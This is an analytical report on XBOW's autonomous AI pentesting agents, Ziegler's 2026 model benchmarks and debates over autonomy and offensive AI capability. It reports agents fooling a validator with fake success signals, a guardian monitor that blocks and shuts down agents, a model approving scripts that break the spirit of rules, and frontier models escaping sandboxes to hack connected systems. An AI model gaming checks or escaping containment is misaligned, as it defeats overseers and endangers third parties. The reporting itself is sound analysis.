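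Human hackers increasingly use AI, which makes a contest between people and machines harder to define. *Navigating the AI Wave* (Lee, 2026) dates the start of large-scale AI-driven reporting on HackerOne to February 2026. Reports reached a record in the third quarter, 130% above the year before. By November, HackerOne's own agents were handling close to half of all reports, mainly clear-cut cases such as spam and duplicates.

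### The dispute over "fully autonomous"

Waisman called XBOW "fully autonomous" and wrote that it needs no human input, but he also disclosed that XBOW's security staff reviewed every finding before submission. He said the review was to comply with HackerOne's policy on automated tools. Ziegler repeated the explanation in 2026, writing that there was "no human in the loop" and that people reviewed findings for compliance but did not help find or exploit the flaws.

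The policy requires more than "compliance" suggests. Prins wrote in February 2025 that hackbots must not yet operate fully autonomously, and that human experts must "investigate, validate, and confirm" every potential flaw before submitting it. If XBOW followed that rule, its staff checked whether the findings were real, though they may have rejected very few. A Hacker News commenter asked how many findings the team reviewed to arrive at its submissions, but no one answered in the discussion. Without that number, nobody outside XBOW can tell how much of the 41% acceptance rate is due to the agent and how much to the reviewers.

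Mayoral-Vilches (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, argues that the human review of XBOW's reports is enough on its own to show that XBOW isn't autonomous. He adapts the scale used for self-driving cars, from level 0 (no tools) to level 5 (no human needed under any conditions), and puts XBOW at level 3 or 4. In his view, anyone who can veto a report is part of the system, and a validator is only a scripted test that can't judge a new kind of case. He worries that customers who believe these tools are fully autonomous will supervise them too little. He also builds a competing system, which he puts at level 4.

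By his strict standard, no agent on a platform that requires human review could count as autonomous, however good it was. Separating the stages of the work is more useful. De Moor told CyberScoop that a person gives XBOW a web address and perhaps some login details, and it then runs by itself until it reports its exploits. None of the critics showed that staff helped during that stage. But people corrected the programme rules, reviewed the findings and withdrew some reports afterwards. "Autonomous" therefore describes the search for flaws on a chosen site much better than it does the whole HackerOne campaign.

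Ziegler's 2026 claim of "zero false positives" has a similar problem. He writes that one system discovers flaws, "deterministic logic" decides which are real, and XBOW reports only those that pass. But Waisman had said that validation sometimes uses a language model, and de Moor and Ziegler admitted in their GPT-5 post that the validator had passed some invalid cross-site scripting findings. Dolan-Gavitt's talk, which had "zero false positives" in its title, described three ways agents had fooled that validator by producing the expected signal without a real flaw. XBOW fixes such gaps as it finds them, but a new model may find others. In 2025, de Moor put the false-positive rate at between 0 and 10%, depending on the type of flaw, but stressed that XBOW validated everything it sent to HackerOne.

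By August 2025 Waisman considered the question that had brought XBOW to HackerOne "decisively answered", and said the company would stop trying to climb the leaderboard and focus on testing customers' software before release. XBOW would still use HackerOne to try out its most experimental features before customers received them. Waisman added that the product was meant to take over pentesters' routine work so they could look for new kinds of flaws and flaws specific to one application.

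## Ziegler's 2026 model tests and his view of attack and defence

In 2026 Ziegler published a series of tests of new language models. Several developers had given XBOW early access, so he often published on or near the day a model came out. He relies heavily on these tests for his views on how AI is changing the contest between attackers and defenders.

### Testing models on flaws XBOW had already found

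XBOW tests models on open-source applications in which it once found a real flaw, each frozen at the vulnerable version. Ziegler's team puts a new model into XBOW's agent and runs it against every application. The usual limit of 80 actions applies, and a flaw counts as found only once a validator confirms the exploit. The main score is the miss rate, the share of these known flaws that the agent fails to find. *GPT-5.5* (Ziegler, 2026), an April post that XBOW also credits to his colleague Steve Buckley, gives the miss rates below.

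| Model | Miss rate | Odds of discovery |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 40% | 1.5 to 1 |
| Opus 4.6 | 18% | 4.6 to 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 10% | 9 to 1 |

In *Mythos for Offensive Security* (Ziegler, 2026), published in May, Ziegler argued that the odds of finding a flaw (the hit rate divided by the miss rate) are often more instructive than the hit rate alone, which has little room to rise once models find most of the flaws. A site's owner cares most about the flaws that remain undiscovered, and GPT-5.5 left only about half as many as Opus 4.6. The odds roughly doubled between the two models, while the hit rate rose only from 82% to 90%.

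Odds also magnify the effect of chance. If the set held 100 flaws, an agent that missed seven instead of ten would raise its odds from 9 to more than 13, yet a difference of three flaws could easily be chance. Ziegler's posts don't give the size of the set.

The set also contains only flaws that XBOW had already found, so it excludes any kind of flaw that XBOW's agents have always overlooked. A 10% miss rate therefore doesn't mean that the agent finds 90% of the flaws on a customer's site. Newer models may have an extra advantage, because open-source projects publish their fixes, which may have entered the training data.

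Even so, the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 is too large to dismiss. GPT-5.5 found more vulnerabilities without source code than GPT-5 did with it. When GPT-5.5 also had the source code, it found so many that Ziegler declared the white-box version of the benchmark dead.

A week earlier, counting actions had almost misled him when he tested Anthropic's Opus 4.7 for *Smaller Bites, Bigger Meals* (Ziegler, 2026). The model found noticeably fewer flaws than older models in the same number of actions. But Opus 4.6 wrote long scripts that tried several ideas at once, whereas 4.7 took small, targeted steps and made more progress for the same number of tokens. In 2025, counting actions had made GPT-5 look better than it was because it did more in each one.

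Some of the tests cover simpler skills, such as clicking one small button among several to log in to a site. In 200 such cases, Opus 4.6 clicked accurately 54.5% of the time and Opus 4.7 did so 98.5% of the time. Another test covers whether agents give up when they should. GPT-5.5 still sometimes carried on too long, but half as often as earlier GPT models. Ziegler suspects that training makes it hard for models to learn when to give up, because it rewards them for pleasing people, and few people like being told to stop.

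### Mythos Preview, "a brain without a body"

Anthropic invited XBOW to assess Mythos Preview before making it available to most customers. Ten XBOW staff tried the model in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and in XBOW's own agents. In XBOW's agents, Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6, or 55% fewer when both models had the source code.

If Opus 4.6 still missed 18%, a 42% cut puts Mythos Preview's miss rate at about 10%, the same as GPT-5.5's. At least for web applications, that supports the subtitle of Ziegler's April post, which called GPT-5.5's hacking "Mythos-like". Mythos did much better than GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench, an outside test of how far a model can get in exploiting flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Mythos Outperforms GPT5.5 on Google Chrome Vulnerability Exploits, Says New Benchmark*, Mythos reached the top level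 on 21 of 41 flaws and GPT-5.5 on two, though people occasionally gave Mythos a hint. Ziegler's colleagues had also found Mythos strong at this kind of work, which involves compiled programs instead of websites.

Ziegler called the model "a brain without a body". Auditing source code mostly takes reading and reasoning. Attacking a live site also requires tools to send requests, software to keep the agent within its limits, and a way to confirm that an attack worked. Many flaws also don't show in an application's code, because they come from how someone configured it or combined it with other software.

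To test the point, his team took away either the source code or the live site. Losing the live site hurt results more, even though every flaw in the set was visible in the code. This is less surprising given that a flaw counted only if the agent produced a working exploit, which it couldn't try out without the site. The test is therefore much stronger evidence about exploiting flaws than about spotting them. XBOW sells the "body" in Ziegler's metaphor, as he more or less acknowledged when he described safe access to live sites as the company's value proposition.

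Mythos Preview's judgment was mixed. XBOW's staff had labelled a set of scripts, all of them close calls, as safe or unsafe to run against a customer's site. Mythos matched their labels 77.8% of the time, compared with 81.2% for Opus 4.6. Anthropic's much smaller Haiku 4.5 reached 90.1%, but XBOW had tuned the prompts for it. When Ziegler read Mythos's reasoning, he found that it was often defensible. It would approve a script that broke the spirit of the rules but not their letter.

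Anthropic had said that Mythos Preview would cost five times as much as an Opus model. Ziegler found that it was not the best model at equal running cost, and concluded that letting GPT-5.5 work for longer was often better value.

### Cheaper models

By summer Ziegler was more interested in price. In XBOW's *The Rise of Affordable Models* he tested Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download and run on their own computers. He compared Mythos to a Ferrari and looked for a model more like a Toyota. He argued that an attacker needs only a model that finds one real flaw before the search costs more than it is worth. A cheap model can therefore pay for itself even if it fails on most targets.

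He judged GLM-5.2 as capable as a strong closed model from several months earlier and expected open-weight models to match Mythos in about half a year. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, rated GLM-5.2 higher, having found it on par with leading American models in their own evaluations, at roughly half the cost.

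Ziegler explained the change in an interview for CyberScoop's *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking*. Six months earlier, he said, an open-source model on a long task "would just get lost", so giving it extra time was a waste. Now, he said, a cheap model can use that time to overtake an expensive one. He added that this trade-off already favours cheap models for attackers.

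xAI's Grok 4.5 did best in the middle of the price range. In XBOW's *Grok 4.5 Poised To Take Over the Middle*, Ziegler reported that it eventually solved about 93% of the benchmark. On a budget of about $1 per attempt, it solved 75%, while the nearest alternatives solved about 65%. It used tokens about as efficiently as GPT-5.5, so most of its advantage came from xAI's prices, which the company can change at any time. Ziegler has since compared Grok 4.7 with Grok 4.6 in a post listed on XBOW's *AI Evaluation* page.

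### The reply to the International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, assesses AI's abilities and risks with guidance from more than 100 experts. Ziegler replied to its second edition in March 2026. By his summary, the experts had concluded that fully autonomous attacks "aren't possible yet". He thought this was fair for general-purpose models but out of date for systems built specifically to hack.

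Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) stated both a strong and a weak version of the claim in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. In their summary of the evidence on cyberattacks, they wrote that AI systems "cannot yet execute them autonomously", which is close to Ziegler's paraphrase. In the full text, they wrote only that nobody had reported an AI system carrying out an end-to-end attack in the real world. They added that AI systems "cannot reliably execute long, multi-stage attack sequences", because agents issue irrelevant commands, lose track of what they have done and fail to recover from simple errors.

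They cited de Moor and Ziegler's XBOW post on GPT-5 as a case where outsiders, using better supporting software, had reportedly got more out of a model than tests before its release had shown.

Ziegler's main counterexample is a 48-step attack. XBOW's agent began with a minor flaw that let it make a server fetch addresses it chose, although it couldn't see the replies. It then crafted image files that made the server's mapping software open a private file and convert the contents into the pixels of an image one pixel high. The agent rebuilt the file byte by byte from those pixels. Ziegler wrote that the whole sequence was hard, although no single step was.

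This shows that an agent can complete a long sequence, but not how reliably, because Ziegler didn't say how many similar attempts had failed.

His other example, about encryption, is less conclusive. Bengio and colleagues had written that AI lacks the precise numerical reasoning needed to break encryption. Ziegler replied that XBOW's agent had decrypted a cookie in 17.5 minutes by sending altered copies to a practice site and noting which error came back. But this attack exploits a careless use of encryption rather than breaking the encryption method itself. Ziegler agreed that current AI couldn't break the methods themselves, so he and Bengio's group disagreed little on this point.

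He also objected to the estimate that AI agents can reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, pointing out that XBOW had matched what a pentester did in 40 hours. But he also estimated that each of the coordinator's hundreds of tasks would take a person about 30 minutes, which is consistent with the estimate for a single agent. His main point is that good software can combine many short tasks into a long job, and later evidence supports this. In an Anthropic experiment that CyberScoop described, agents working separately on 15 open-source projects found 21 flaws, while agents that shared information found 266 using about four times as many tokens.

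Ziegler conceded that Bengio and colleagues were writing about whole intrusions, in which an attacker gets in, moves from one computer to others, stays hidden and steals data. XBOW works within a scope agreed with the customer and stops once it has proved a flaw, so his evidence counts against their claim about long sequences but not their claim about whole intrusions. His forecast for whole intrusions was that the gap between autonomous pentesting and autonomous intrusion was closing faster than they expected.

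### Attackers, defenders and safeguards

Ziegler thinks defenders can manage all this if they act soon, since the abilities that help attackers also help defenders. He wrote that by 2025 attackers were exploiting roughly 30% of vulnerabilities on or before the day of disclosure, and that the public catalogue of known flaws had grown by more than 48,000 that year. The 30% presumably covers only flaws that attackers exploit at all, since 30% of 48,000 would be more than 14,000 a year. He argued that when the gap between flaw and attack shrinks to days or hours, a company that commissions a pentest once a year or once a quarter is exposed most of the time. He called continuous automated testing, which XBOW sells, "the only way to match the pace".

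Testing more often still makes sense because software changes between tests, but it doesn't remove one advantage attackers have. Ziegler's colleague Ciccone (2026), in *Mythos and GPT-5.5 Will Find a Lot of Vulnerabilities. Is That Enough?*, pointed out that an attacker needs only one way in, while a defender has to look for all of them. If a site has ten flaws and the defender's agent has an independent 90% chance of finding each, it finds all ten only about 35% of the time. In practice the defender probably does somewhat better, because a flaw its agent misses is likely to be hard for an attacker's agent to find too, and the defender can give its agent the source code.

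After a flaw is found, someone must also assess it, assign it to a team, repair it and check the repair, as Ciccone noted. AI can help with this too. Google told SecurityWeek that language models now draft candidate fixes for most of the vulnerabilities it finds in Chrome. But a regional hospital that relies on an outside supplier for its software can't fix flaws nearly as fast.

Ziegler's other theme is how to keep an attacking agent under control. He argued that agents act too quickly for a person to notice a problem and press a stop button, so software must check each command before it runs. *Grok 4.5 Is Powerful. The System Around It Makes It Safe*, which he wrote with his colleague Maria Knorps, describes how XBOW does this. A separate "guardian", part ordinary program and part language model, compares each proposed command with the safety rules. It blocks a forbidden command and tells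 the agent why, so that the agent can try something else. XBOW shuts down an agent that keeps trying forbidden commands.

Grok 4.5's results illustrate why Ziegler and Knorps count blocks and shutdowns separately. The guardian blocked its commands at least as often as those of several other models, but XBOW almost never had to shut down a Grok agent, because the agents changed course when corrected. Ziegler and Knorps consider this a good combination for hacking, because a model that never proposes anything risky will miss serious flaws. However, they gave no rates, and the guardian can be wrong. Even Haiku, which scored 90.1% on the earlier set of scripts, misjudged about one close call in ten.

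These controls protect XBOW's customers from XBOW's agents, but they don't stop a criminal from downloading an open-weight model and running it without a guardian.

### Open or restricted access

Ziegler's colleagues set out XBOW's position on whether developers should restrict their strongest hacking models. When Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it gave access only to selected organisations, so that they could secure their software first. In *GPT-5.5*, a company post published on the same day as Ziegler's, Waisman and de Moor (2026) called this a "private club" and compared it to vendor-sec, an invitation-only mailing list on which software makers shared unpublished flaws around 2000. Flaws leaked from the list anyway, they wrote, and outsiders were the last to know. They preferred OpenAI's broad release of GPT-5.5, provided that users are identifiable and their activity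 leaves a record.

They are right that small organisations need help and rarely receive invitations. But they conceded that restriction gives defenders a brief head start, which was Anthropic's purpose. Two months later Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public with added safeguards, so it had only delayed general access. XBOW had an interest in the outcome, since it was partnering with OpenAI and planned to offer GPT-5.5 to its customers.

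OpenAI later set its own limits on offensive requests. Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026) reported that on OpenAI's test of advanced offensive requests, the standard GPT-5.6 completed 1.5% and a special cybersecurity version completed 95%. Ziegler's work on cheap models suggests a limit to both companies' policies. If only the best model could do useful hacking, he wrote, the problem would be "relatively contained", but a good open-weight model is beyond any developer's control.

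### Events since the forecast

In August XBOW built an exploit that let a web page run code on a visitor's Windows computer through Chrome. Dolan-Gavitt, not Ziegler, did the work and described it in *Zero to Calc in Six Days* (Dolan-Gavitt, 2026). The exploit combined three previously unknown flaws, one each in Chrome's JavaScript engine, an image decoder and the program that handles crashes. Google paid $250,000 for it. Dolan-Gavitt estimated that before language models, four people would have needed six to nine months to build it.

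The six days followed months of preparation, including an earlier Chrome exploit that took two months. According to The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain* (2026), AI charges for the six days came to about $40,000. Agents searched the code, tested ideas and drafted the exploit, while people chose the targets, challenged the results and decided which flaws to combine. The work supports Ziegler's view on speed but provides little evidence about autonomy. Google's fixes for two of the flaws arrived 18 and 27 days after XBOW finished, which illustrates the gap between finding flaws and fixing them.

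Anthropic reported similar work in October. According to The Hacker News' *Anthropic's Unreleased AI Model Chains Flaws Into Working Chrome, Safari, Windows* (2026), an unreleased model built five working attacks in laboratory tests, each combining several flaws. The targets included Chrome, Safari, Windows and Linux. Developers have since fixed the reported flaws. Like XBOW's exploit, these attacks show skill at breaking into software, but not whether an agent could then move through a company's network and steal its data.

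Incidents at the AI companies provide more direct evidence about whole intrusions. CyberScoop reported that by summer, frontier models at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and other companies had escaped from sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, and hacked into parts of the internet connected with their projects. Ziegler said this should alarm lawmakers.

The escapes lend some support to Ziegler's forecast that the gap was closing, because getting out of one system and into another is part of a whole intrusion. CyberScoop didn't say how far any of the models got, or whether any one of them went through every stage from first access to stolen data. The escapes also fit poorly with Ziegler's explanation, because he had said purpose-built hacking systems were ahead, and CyberScoop attributed these break-ins to the AI companies' own frontier models.
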